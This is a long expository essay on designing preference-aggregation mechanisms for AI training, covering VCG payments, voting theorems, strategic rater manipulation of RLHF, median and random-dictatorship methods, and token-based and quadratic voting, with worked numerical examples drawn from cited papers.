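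The company can also cheat, because each charge depends on reports that the payer doesn't see. It could raise user 1's charge from 4 to 9 by inventing a user who would lose 5 from X. Identity checks and outside audits would help, and both are much easier with a few hospitals than with anonymous users.

### Wealth and the quasilinear assumption

Like the menu auction, these designs give more influence to people with more money. Dütting and colleagues note that bids set each participant's weight in their auction, whereas comparable methods without money treat everyone equally. In the earlier example with incomes of 16 and 100, the poorer person would pay up to 7 for A and the richer one up to 19 for B, so B also wins under an ordinary VCG rule.

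The company could give poorer people's reports more weight. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) describes a weighted form of VCG that allows this. If the poorer person's report counts three times as much, A wins by 21 to 19, and the charge is 19 divided by 3, or about 6.3, which this person is willing to pay. However, the company must know who is poor without taking people's word for it, or everyone would claim to be poor.

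The deeper objection is that the designs by Sun and colleagues and by Soumalias and colleagues regain the menu auction's efficiency by bringing back its assumption of quasilinear utility. The token auction doesn't need that assumption, but it isn't guaranteed to be efficient.

VCG can fail when each additional dollar people pay matters more to them than the last. The person with an income of 100 and the square-root formula would pay up to 19 for an action worth 1 unit and up to 36 for one worth 2 units. A second person gains 18 from the 1-unit action and nothing from the other. If both report honestly, the 1-unit action wins with a total of 37, against 36 for the 2-unit action. The first person then pays nothing and has a utility of 11.

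This person has paid nothing and would now pay 19 to switch to the 2-unit action, which would cost the other person only 18, so the result is inefficient. Honesty isn't optimal either, because the first person could claim that the 2-unit action is worth 38, get it for a charge of 18, and have a utility of about 11.06.

VCG went wrong because it calculated the value of the difference between the two actions as 36 minus 19, or 17, when that difference was worth 19 to someone who had paid nothing. Ma and colleagues show that VCG works only if this value stays the same however much a person is already paying, and they call such preferences parallel. People have parallel preferences if each of them values every dollar equally, even if a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. When preferences are parallel, VCG chooses the action for which people would together pay the most.

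If preferences might not be parallel, the options for a strategyproof method are very limited. Ma and colleagues consider choices between three or more options, where people may value the options in any way and all but one person might have a preference that isn't parallel. They look for strategyproof methods that keep VCG's other main features, which are that the method involves no chance, any option can win, no honest participant does worse than getting their least favorite option for free, and nobody receives money. The only such methods let one person choose, at prices fixed in advance. This limit doesn't apply when there are only two options, so VCG can settle a single choice between X and Y, but a model can behave in far more than two ways.

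Auctions of several identical items have a similar problem. Baisa (2020), in *Efficient multiunit auctions for normal goods*, finds that an auction with two bidders can still be efficient and encourage honest bidding if a single number describes each bidder's preferences. This becomes impossible when describing a bidder takes several numbers, if the seller must not pay out more than it takes in. Describing preferences about a model's behavior would surely take several numbers.

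How much this matters depends on the size of the charges. The theorem by Ma and colleagues requires that no one ever gain from lying, but a company could tolerate lies that gain almost nothing. If the stakes in the example were a hundred times smaller, the person would pay 0.1999 for the first step and 0.1997 for the next, so the amount per step would be nearly constant. A hospital that pays a small part of its budget to adjust a shared model is probably close to this case, while a person with little money and a strong interest in how the model behaves is not.

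## The case for treating ratings as votes

Elections work without payments. Each voter gets one ballot, however much they care about the result, and cannot buy another. If a developer counted ratings as votes, the rich would have no advantage, and nobody would have to put a price on a chatbot's tone. But the voting rule would also have to give raters a reason to be honest, and Sun and colleagues needed payments to do that.

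When there are only two options, a majority vote removes any incentive to exaggerate. A person who prefers X to Y can do no better than vote for X, and cannot vote for it more strongly. Users 2 and 3 still outvote user 1, as they did with ratings.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The problem returns when there are more than two options. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently studied voting rules that involve no chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and have at least three options that could win. They proved that every such rule either lets one voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences.

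Ratings are no exception. As Halpern and colleagues explain, standard reward learning works like a voting rule known as the Borda count if it has enough comparisons and can score every answer separately. When all pairs of answers are equally common in the data, an answer in effect gets a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. The table shows the points for four answers and three raters:

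| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (A, B, C, D) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 (B, A, C, D) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 (C, B, A, D) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **5** | **0** |
| Rater 1 lies (A, D, C, B) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **New total** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **2** |

B wins if everyone is honest. Rater 1 prefers A and can get it by moving B from second place to last.

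Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The theorem applies to that rule too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators may act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their feedback, and recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda.

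The theorem shows that opportunities to lie exist. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the theorem does not show how difficult they are to exploit. Rater 1 had to know roughly how the others would vote, and one lie was enough only because the result was close. In a pool of thousands, a rater would rarely know that much, and a single lie would rarely change the result.

Another solution is to limit which preferences people can have. Suppose three raters' favorite answer lengths are 100, 200 and 600 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their favorite. If the developer uses the average, 300 words, the third rater can raise it to 600 by claiming to want 1,500. If the developer uses the median, 200 words, the third rater can't gain by lying, because any claim above 200 leaves the median unchanged and any claim below 200 lowers it.

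### How one rater can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues study how strategic raters can affect RLHF. They describe each answer by its features, such as warmth or detail, and each rater by the weight they give each feature. To calculate an answer's value to a rater, they multiply each feature by the rater's weight for it and add the results.

The developer can't see the weights but can use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate them from raters' comparisons. The formula treats a more consistent choice as a stronger preference, so raters can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they would if they answered honestly.

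In one of the paper's examples, two raters share a model that can give one of two answers. Answer A has 0.5 units of warmth and 0.5 of detail, while B has 0.75 units of warmth and no detail. Rater 1 cares only about warmth and rater 2 only about detail, both with a weight of 1. The developer wants the largest total value:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
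| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.75** |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| **New total** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

The lie changes the developer's choice from A to B and raises rater 1's true value from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off rater.

The harm can be far larger than the liar's gain. Suppose ten raters each gain almost 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gains 0.01 from B and nothing from A. B also has many bullet points, which nobody cares about, but the eleventh rater pretends to care only about them. The method limits how strong a preference anyone can claim, but here the limit is ten times the strength of each other rater's preference, so this one lie outweighs all ten. The developer chooses B, and the total gain falls from nearly 10 to 0.01.

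This example concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each rater's weights separately and then maximizes a cautious estimate of the total. More data would not help, because Kleine Buening and colleagues already assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons from every rater.

### What honesty can cost

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, but without payments the method might do *k* times worse than the best model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this using a single prompt with many possible answers. Each answer has its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A strategyproof method that doesn't use randomness must then either always follow the same rater or have at most two answers it can ever choose.

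A method that follows one rater and a method that considers only two answers can both choose very poor answers. Suppose the first method follows rater 1, who values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while nine other raters value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. It chooses A, for a total value of about 1, although B would have given almost 10. The second method does even worse if nobody likes either of the two answers it considers.

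The developer could also draw a rater at random and give that person's favorite answer, a method called random dictatorship. It is strategyproof because a rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn, and then the rater wants it to be accurate. But suppose ten raters each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favorite, for a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 9.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues show, using an extension of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that involve chance, that no strategyproof method avoids losses of this size.

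If no answer has a negative value to anyone, a random dictatorship never does worse than this limit. Each of the *k* raters has a 1-in-*k* chance of getting their favorite, so the average total value is at least 1/*k* of the best possible. No strategyproof method can guarantee a larger share.

### The median method

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the situations their method has to handle and accept that it will be only approximately strategyproof. The method has four steps:

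1. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, it marks out a range of weights that would also fit the comparisons reasonably well. More comparisons make the range smaller.
3. It picks one set of weights from each rater's range and takes the median for each feature. Repeating this for every possible combination of picks gives a set of possible medians.
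4. It judges each possible model by the least favorable of these medians and trains the model that does best by this cautious standard.

Suppose three raters put weights of 3, 1 and −2 on brevity, and the developer knows these weights exactly. The median is 1, so the method makes answers as brief as it can. If the third rater claims a weight of −20, the average falls from about 0.7 to −5.3, but the median remains 1.

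This works only if the developer can adjust every feature independently, so that making answers warmer never restricts how detailed they can be. Formally, the average features of all possible models must form a box. The warmth and detail example fails this condition because the only way to get more warmth was to give up all the detail, which gave Rater 1 a reason to lie about detail.

When the features form a box, each can be set to its maximum or minimum without affecting the others. With an odd number of raters, the median weight is positive exactly when most raters have a positive weight. The method then amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, and raters have no reason to lie in a majority vote between two options.

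In practice the developer has only estimates. A rater with a weak preference for brevity might worry that the estimate will come out negative by mistake, and might exaggerate to be safe. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater's gain from lying is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most

constant × *κ* × √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) / *n*)

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, and *κ* is small if the rater's comparisons cover every way the model could behave. With four times as many comparisons, the limit is half as large. Exaggeration to be safe also does no harm to the method's welfare guarantee, since it only makes the direction of a rater's preference clearer.

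The guarantee is that average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

constant × √(*d* log(*k*/*δ*) / *k*) + constant × *k* × *c* × √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) / *n*)

where *c* is small if the comparisons tell the developer enough about the best model. The part before the plus sign allows for the difference between the median and the average, and it shrinks as more people rate. The rest allows for errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each of them has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep this part from growing. A company with thousands of raters who each make a few dozen comparisons would get no useful guarantee.

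The argument that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows also has a gap. It holds if opinions are symmetric around the average, but it can fail if they are lopsided. In the example with X and Y, let a positive weight mean a preference for X. The weights are 10, −2 and −2, so the average is 2 and the median is −2. With 3,000 users in the same proportions, the average would still be 2 and the median would still be −2. The median method would therefore still choose Y, even though X produces two and a half times the total gain.

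### Voting on each query

A more favorable view of ordinary RLHF comes from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They also describe answers by features and people by weights, but their model faces a series of queries, each with two possible answers. They measure a person's welfare as the average over all queries of

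*g* × (*p* − 1/2)

where *g* is how much more the person values the first answer than the second, and *p* is the probability that the model gives the first. A model that tosses a coin gives everyone a welfare of zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF with pooled ratings gives each person the same welfare, averaged over all queries, as a system that answers each query by asking a randomly drawn rater. If 70% of raters prefer the short answer to every query, the random-rater system gives the short answer 70% of the time. The result holds because the best-fitting model chooses answers with the same average features as the answers raters choose, and in this setting welfare depends only on those averages.

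The result assumes that raters see the same mix of queries as users, and that the finished model chooses each answer with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. But Halpern and colleagues note that strong optimization can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often a model gives each answer. A model trained this way would give the short answer much more than 70% of the time, which is closer to a majority vote.

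A developer could also choose a voting rule deliberately. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting query by query is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always determines the answer. Majority voting meets both conditions, as does choosing each answer with probability equal to its share of the votes. Each vote affects only one query, and a person's welfare is a sum over queries, so nobody can do better than by always voting for the answer they prefer.

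Using vote shares gives everyone the same average welfare as a random dictatorship. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater, because a single model can produce this welfare, exactly or as closely as desired, by varying its answers.

In the example with X and Y, a random dictatorship chooses X a third of the time:

| | Chance of X | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100% | 10 |
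| Coin toss | 50% | 7 |
| Random dictatorship | 33% | 6 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 4 |

A random dictatorship does better than a majority vote here because it sometimes lets the minority decide, but it does worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's worst-case loss is unbounded, meaning that it may achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible improvement over a coin toss. The danger is greatest when a few people care intensely about an outcome and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

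This is consistent with the guarantee of at least 1/*k* of the best total, because that guarantee is for gains measured from zero. In the example, 6 is more than a third of 10 but less than the 7 that a coin toss would give.

None of these rules determines who gets to vote. In pooled RLHF, someone who labels twice as many comparisons has twice the weight, and so does someone with two accounts. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already set these weights implicitly when they decide who enters the pool of raters. Under a strategyproof rule, people have no reason to lie about their preferences, but they can still gain influence by voting more often.

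### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Kleine Buening and colleagues find that raters can manipulate RLHF, while Wojtowicz and colleagues find that a limiting form of it is strategyproof. Both results can hold because the papers make different assumptions about what raters report and what the model can choose.

In the example with warmth and detail, rater 1 values B 0.25 more than A, and rater 2 values A 0.5 more than B. Rater 1 pretended to dislike detail, which increased the apparent difference from 0.25 to 0.75. The lie worked because the developer was adding up the strengths of the raters' preferences. In a vote, the most rater 1 could have done to help B was vote for it, which would also have been honest.

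Ordinary comparisons look like votes, but they can reveal strength through label noise, the inconsistency in a rater's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF is also manipulable if raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters can always gain by acting more certain than they are. The table shows what happens if one of ten equally weighted raters always picks the short answer instead of picking it as often as the formula predicts:

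| Extra value of the short answer to the rater | How often an honest rater picks it | Increase in the model's chance of giving it if the rater always picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 2.7 percentage points |
| 2 points | 88% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 5 points | 99.3% | 0.07 percentage points |

Raters with clear preferences have almost nothing to gain by misreporting them, because they already pick their preferred answer nearly every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that RLHF is strategyproof in the limiting case where every rater always picks the answer they prefer.

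Acting more certain is not obviously a lie. If the noise comes from carelessness, a rater who always picks the better answer is doing a good job. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty as choosing with probabilities that match one's true weights, partly to separate manipulation from the correction of noise. But if the noise reflects how strongly people feel, removing it stops raters from exaggerating and also keeps the developer from learning that user 1 cares five times as much about X as user 2 does about Y.

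The number of possible answers matters just as much. The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues uses prompts with three or more answers, which raters may rank in any order. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow only two answers per query and assume that people's gains add up across queries. In the Borda example, rater 1 could falsely rank B below D without losing anything, because the developer would use only one of the four answers. If the model also had to choose between B and D for real users, the false ranking would make it choose D more often, which rater 1 would not want.

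The assumption of two answers is a serious simplification, because language models can give a huge number of answers to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask people to vote on a limited set of yes-or-no questions about a model's behavior, such as whether it should use emojis. This would fit the theory better, as long as people's views on one question didn't depend on how the others were decided. Someone who wants short answers only if they are also blunt doesn't meet that condition.

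### Losses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose with real preferences. They used four sets of choices between two options:

- **Kidney allocation:** people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on five characteristics such as years of waiting and expected years of life gained.
- **Food distribution:** 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about who should receive donated food.
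- **Trolley problems:** people taking part in the online Moral Machine experiment chose between two groups of characters, such as doctors, children or dogs.
- **LLM responses:** 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries, compared answers from language models. The researchers reduced each answer to 15 features.

They estimated every participant's weights and calculated the best possible improvement in total welfare over a coin toss. The table shows how much of this improvement is lost if each participant is equally likely to be the dictator, along with the average split between the majority and the minority:

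| Dataset | Average split | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| LLM responses | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 70.5 to 29.5 | 41.8% |

These losses are large but far below the worst case. With 2,387 raters, the limit proved by Kleine Buening and colleagues would allow a loss of more than 99.9%. People in these datasets agreed too much for losses that large, and the losses were smaller where they agreed more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things but differed in how much each one mattered to them.

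However, the data could not have revealed every kind of loss. A random dictatorship does especially badly when it misses a compromise answer that everyone ranks second, which cannot happen when a query has only two answers. A small group's unusual and intense need might also go unnoticed if none of the 15 features captures it.

Part of the measured loss comes from choosing at random. Suppose ten people have equal stakes in a query and split 8 to 2. The majority's answer is best, but a random dictatorship gives the other one 20% of the time and so loses 40% of the possible improvement over a coin toss. A majority vote would lose nothing in this case and would be just as strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report how majority voting would do on the four datasets, but the high agreement suggests that it would often do better. Under majority voting, however, a group outvoted on every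 query would never get its way.

The welfare estimates are also rough. The researchers inferred how much people care from how consistently they chose, so a careful participant may appear to care more than a hasty one. For the trolley problems, the estimated weights correctly predicted only about 60% of the choices held back for testing, compared with 74.5% for the LLM responses and almost 88% for the kidney choices. And because participants had no reason to manipulate the results, the figures show how much welfare is lost under a random dictatorship when people are honest, but not how much they would lie under other rules.

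Averages can hide harm to individuals. In the LLM data, a random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and even the model with the largest total welfare each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to train a model that maximizes total welfare without letting anyone fall below a chosen minimum. Protecting the few people who would have fallen below it reduced the group's average welfare. This method again depends on how strongly people say they feel, so anyone could get more protection by overstating their losses.

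## Ways to express how much people care without money

A majority vote keeps raters honest by ignoring how much they care. Ordinary comparisons preserve some of that information because people choose more consistently when more is at stake. But once someone picks the same answer every time, caring more can't change their choices. A developer can therefore train the wrong model even if every rater is honest.

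### What honest comparisons leave out

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as

distortion = (best achievable average utility) / (average utility that the method delivers)

for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of what was possible. The developer has as many comparisons as it likes, so the loss comes entirely from what comparisons leave out.

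Each answer gives a person a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and the person prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−*β*(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to each person separately. The parameter *β* describes how sharply choices respond to utility. At 0, everyone would choose at random, and at very large values, everyone would always pick the answer they liked better. With a *β* of 5, someone who gains 0.1 more from A picks it 62% of the time, and someone who gains 1 more picks it 99% of the time. The second person has ten times as much at stake, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

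A small group with a lot at stake can therefore disappear from the data. Suppose that 2.5% of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while everyone else gains 0.01 from every answer except A. The small group nearly always picks A, and everyone else picks the other answer over A about 51% of the time. Every answer, including A, then wins half of its comparisons, so the developer can't tell them apart, even though A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others.

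Gölz and colleagues show that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) / (1 − *e*^−*β*)

For large *β* this is close to *β*/2. RLHF does worse, even if the developer lets training change the model as much as it likes. Its distortion is then at most the square of this number, and for large *β* it is at least about *β*:

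| *β* | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a model that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other model the developer could have trained, rather than giving each answer a score. The best possible model is one of those opponents, so it wins at most half of its comparisons against the chosen model. Its average utility can therefore be higher than the chosen model's by at most the factor in the table.

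In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. This doesn't affect the guarantee for Nash learning, but RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. The next example has a *β* of 10:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 users in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 user in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.1** | **0.001** | **0.999** |

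When raters compare A with B, 73% prefer A. Both nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because it has one keen supporter. If C appears 2,000 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, the reward model learns almost entirely from comparisons with C and scores B above A. This does no harm if the developer can train the model to write C. But if the starting model almost never writes C and training can't move it far enough to do so, RLHF trains it to write B, and users get about a hundredth of the benefit A would have given them.

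This example depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly RLHF can perform without that mismatch. All of these figures also apply to the least favorable population. With the real preferences that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, even choosing a rater at random lost only 26% of the possible improvement for language-model answers.

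A developer could avoid the problem by asking each person the same questions many times and recording who gave each answer. The developer could then use the formula to calculate each person's utilities, provided that consistency measures how much people care.

### Asking people for an amount

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the Bradley–Terry formula captures how much people care. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important.

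They also prove that no method can always find the best model from a record of which answer someone prefers for each prompt. Suppose one model does better on a medical question and another does better on a request for a poem. Two people could agree about both comparisons but disagree about which model is better overall, because one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their data would be identical, so any method would choose the wrong model for one of them.

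Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, at about $15 an hour, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. The answers came from Anthropic's HH dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Raters said that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. In some cases, raters gave the value as a multiple of a reference improvement instead of in money.

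The researchers then trained two versions of a small language model, Mistral-7B. One learned from the choices alone, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other used a variant that also tries to match the amounts:

| | Choices only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
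| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favors the preferred answer when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favors the preferred answer when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts barely changed how often the model agreed with raters overall, but with them it did better where raters cared more and worse on style. Both versions lost most of their contests with GPT-4, so the last row is weak evidence of how a stronger model would respond.

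In a simpler test, raters could judge whole models because the two models differed on only three prompts. Training with amounts favored the model the rater preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training with choices alone. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the amounts led to the better model in 92% of those.

These results show that people can say how much they care and that a model can learn from it, but not how to combine the wishes of different people. Whitfill and Slocum assume that all the raters stand in for a single developer, and they divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which removes any sign that one person cares more than another overall.

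The raters also didn't have to pay the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that people give broadly similar answers whether or not they have to pay, but these raters had no personal stake in how the model turned out. In the earlier choice between X and Y, user 1 could answer honestly and still lose if users 2 and 3 exaggerated. Asking for amounts lets people show how strongly they prefer an option, but it doesn't penalize exaggeration.

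### Three decisions instead of one

A fixed budget of tokens can let people express how much they care without money. Everyone receives the same number of tokens and can use them only to influence a series of decisions. Spending a token on one decision leaves fewer for the others, so people have a reason to save their tokens for what matters most to them.

Suppose that users 1, 2 and 3 face three choices between X and Y. In each round, a different user gains 10 from X, and the other two gain 2 each from Y:

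| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total if the majority decides | Total if the strongest interest decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 from X | 2 from Y | 2 from Y | 4 | 10 |
| User 2 | 2 from Y | 10 from X | 2 from Y | 4 | 10 |
| User 3 | 2 from Y | 2 from Y | 10 from X | 4 | 10 |

In a single round, X hurts two of the users unless somebody compensates them. Over three rounds, everyone prefers X every time to Y every time, because getting their way in another round compensates users in place of a payment. Choosing Y three times is therefore not Pareto efficient, although each of the three decisions is Pareto efficient on its own.

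To get this result, the developer could give each user one token. In each round, the option with more tokens wins, and a majority vote settles ties. Suppose user 1 spends their token on X in round 1. User 2 could block this by spending their token on Y, which would create a tie that Y wins in the vote. But user 2 would gain only 2 and would have no token left for round 2, where 10 is at stake. Each user does best by saving their token for the round that matters most to them, so X wins all three times.

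The example works because different users care most in different rounds. If user 1 had 10 at stake in every round, one token could win at most one round, and users 2 and 3 would have no better use for their tokens than trying to block that win. X would still produce the larger total gain in every round, but it would usually lose.

According to Cai, Li and Wu (2026) in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, the general weakness of tokens is that a fixed budget shows which things a person wants most, but not whether that person wants everything more than other people do. With only one item to allocate, tokens show nothing, because anyone who wants it will spend the whole budget. An ordeal, such as a long queue or form, reveals who cares most but wastes people's time. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems in which buyers compete for several items, the better of the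 two approaches achieves at least 1/3.8 of the best possible result after subtracting the waste, although always using the same one can achieve almost none of it in some cases.

### Why linking decisions works

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proves a much more general version of the three-round result. In its first example, two people choose between *a* and *b*. Each has a preference of strength 1 or 2 for one of the options, and the four possibilities are equally likely. If the two disagree, the best choice is the one favored by whoever cares more. But if the choice depended on the strengths they reported, both would always report 2. For a single decision, the best workable rule is a vote, with a coin toss if they disagree. This achieves 6/7 of the possible improvement over tossing a coin every time.

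Now suppose they face 100 such decisions. The rule requires each person to report a strong preference for *a* exactly 25 times, a weak preference for *a* 25 times, and so on. It then makes each decision as if the reports were true. Someone who exaggerates a weak preference has to understate a strong one elsewhere, and so loses influence over a decision they care about more. As the number of decisions grows, the result approaches the full improvement.

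The theorem covers any number of people and options. The designer picks a rule that would be Pareto efficient, on average, if everyone were honest, and requires each person's reports to match how often that person is likely to have each preference. With enough decisions:

- people who are as honest as the quotas allow get close to the intended utility, whatever the others do;
- every equilibrium gives people close to the intended utility;
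- groups that coordinate their lies gain almost nothing.

The last two properties are stronger than those of the menu auction, which has inefficient equilibria, and VCG payments, which two colluding users can defeat. But for groups of three or more, the rule also needs a safeguard that checks whether some people's reports follow a suspicious pattern and replaces those reports with random ones.

Some dishonesty is unavoidable. A person who strongly prefers *a* in 30 of the 100 decisions has to report five of them as something else. The share of these forced lies and the resulting loss both shrink in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions halve the loss. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still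 holds.

The theorem doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because it restricts what people can want. Their preferences must be independent from one decision to the next and from one person to another, their gains must add up across decisions, and the designer must know how common each preference is. In the version of the three-round example where user 1 always has 10 at stake, the designer could set different quotas if they knew this in advance, but not if they had to rely on user 1's word.

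### From payments to tokens

*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) shows how to turn any method that uses payments for a single decision, such as VCG, into one that uses tokens for a series of decisions. As the series gets longer, both the gain from lying and the loss compared with real payments shrink toward zero.

The necessary length of the series depends on people's preferences. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) studies a planner who gives a single resource to one of several people in each round. Over *T* rounds, the loss per round from having no money can shrink as slowly as 1/√*T* or about as fast as 1/*T*. It shrinks faster when people often want the resource almost equally, because the planner can then favor or disfavor someone in a later round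 with little loss to the rest.

These methods also require knowledge of how people's values are distributed. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, point out that past reports are a poor guide to this if people had reasons to lie. They show that a planner can do without this knowledge by occasionally auditing the winner to learn what the resource was worth to them. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A university can check whether a laboratory used its computing time, but auditing how much someone wanted shorter answers from an AI system seems hard.

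A more modest goal requires less information. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026) studies a simple auction where the highest bidder in each round gets an item and gives up the tokens they bid. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the bidders' values. Over a long series, no other way of allocating the items could make every bidder better off by more than 28.3%. This guarantee is weaker than maximizing surplus, and it again concerns items that only one person receives.

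### Quadratic voting

In the three-round example, each user had one token and could only spend or save it. Quadratic voting, developed by the economist Glen Weyl and others, lets people express finer differences in how much they care. Casting *n* votes on a decision costs *n*² tokens, so one vote costs 1 token, two cost 4, and three cost 9. The original proposal used money, but a version with equal token budgets avoids giving the rich more votes.

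Each additional vote on the same decision takes more tokens than the last, which encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care about each decision. If every vote took 1 token and were equally likely to change a result, a person would do best to put the whole budget on the decision they cared about most. Under the quadratic rule, they do better to move some tokens to other decisions, where the next vote takes fewer.

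If each user in the three-round example had 108 tokens, they would cast 10 votes in the round important to them and 2 in each of the others, using 100 + 4 + 4 tokens. X would win every round by 10 votes to 4, and the votes would match the users' gains exactly. This assumes users think each vote is equally likely to matter in every round. If they knew the others' plans, they might divide their tokens differently.

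The economist Alessandra Casella designed an earlier, related system called storable votes, which lets people save votes for later decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein began their own work after seeing her system, and they note that in some cases it makes everyone better off than voting separately on each decision.

### Tokens for something everyone shares

Most research on tokens concerns private goods, such as a seat in a course, which only one person can use. But a model's behavior affects all its users. This tempts people to free-ride, since someone who wants a change may leave others to spend their tokens on it.

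*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, using the example of telescope data that several research groups want. In each round, the organizer decides whether to provide the data and who can see it, and there is a limit on how often it can provide the data. Each research group gets a budget of tokens, and the groups that receive the data must spend 1 token between them.

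Under the simplest rule, everyone gets the data if the bids add up to at least 1, and each group pays in proportion to its bid. If three groups bid 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, they pay 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. But the third group could bid nothing and still get the data, because the other two bids already cover the cost. Onyeze and colleagues therefore also consider rules that can exclude a group that bids too little. These rules make free-riding unprofitable, though they sometimes deny access to people who would have benefited at no extra cost.

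Tokens have no value outside the system, so adding up different people's benefits would be meaningless. Onyeze and colleagues instead judge the result by the core, a standard from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group of users could make all its members better off by using its share of the rounds in which the organizer can provide the good. For example, four of ten users with equal budgets would be entitled to 40% of those rounds.

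Over a long series, their method has an equilibrium that comes within a certain factor of this standard. With *n* users, no group could improve every member's benefit by more than a factor of about

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

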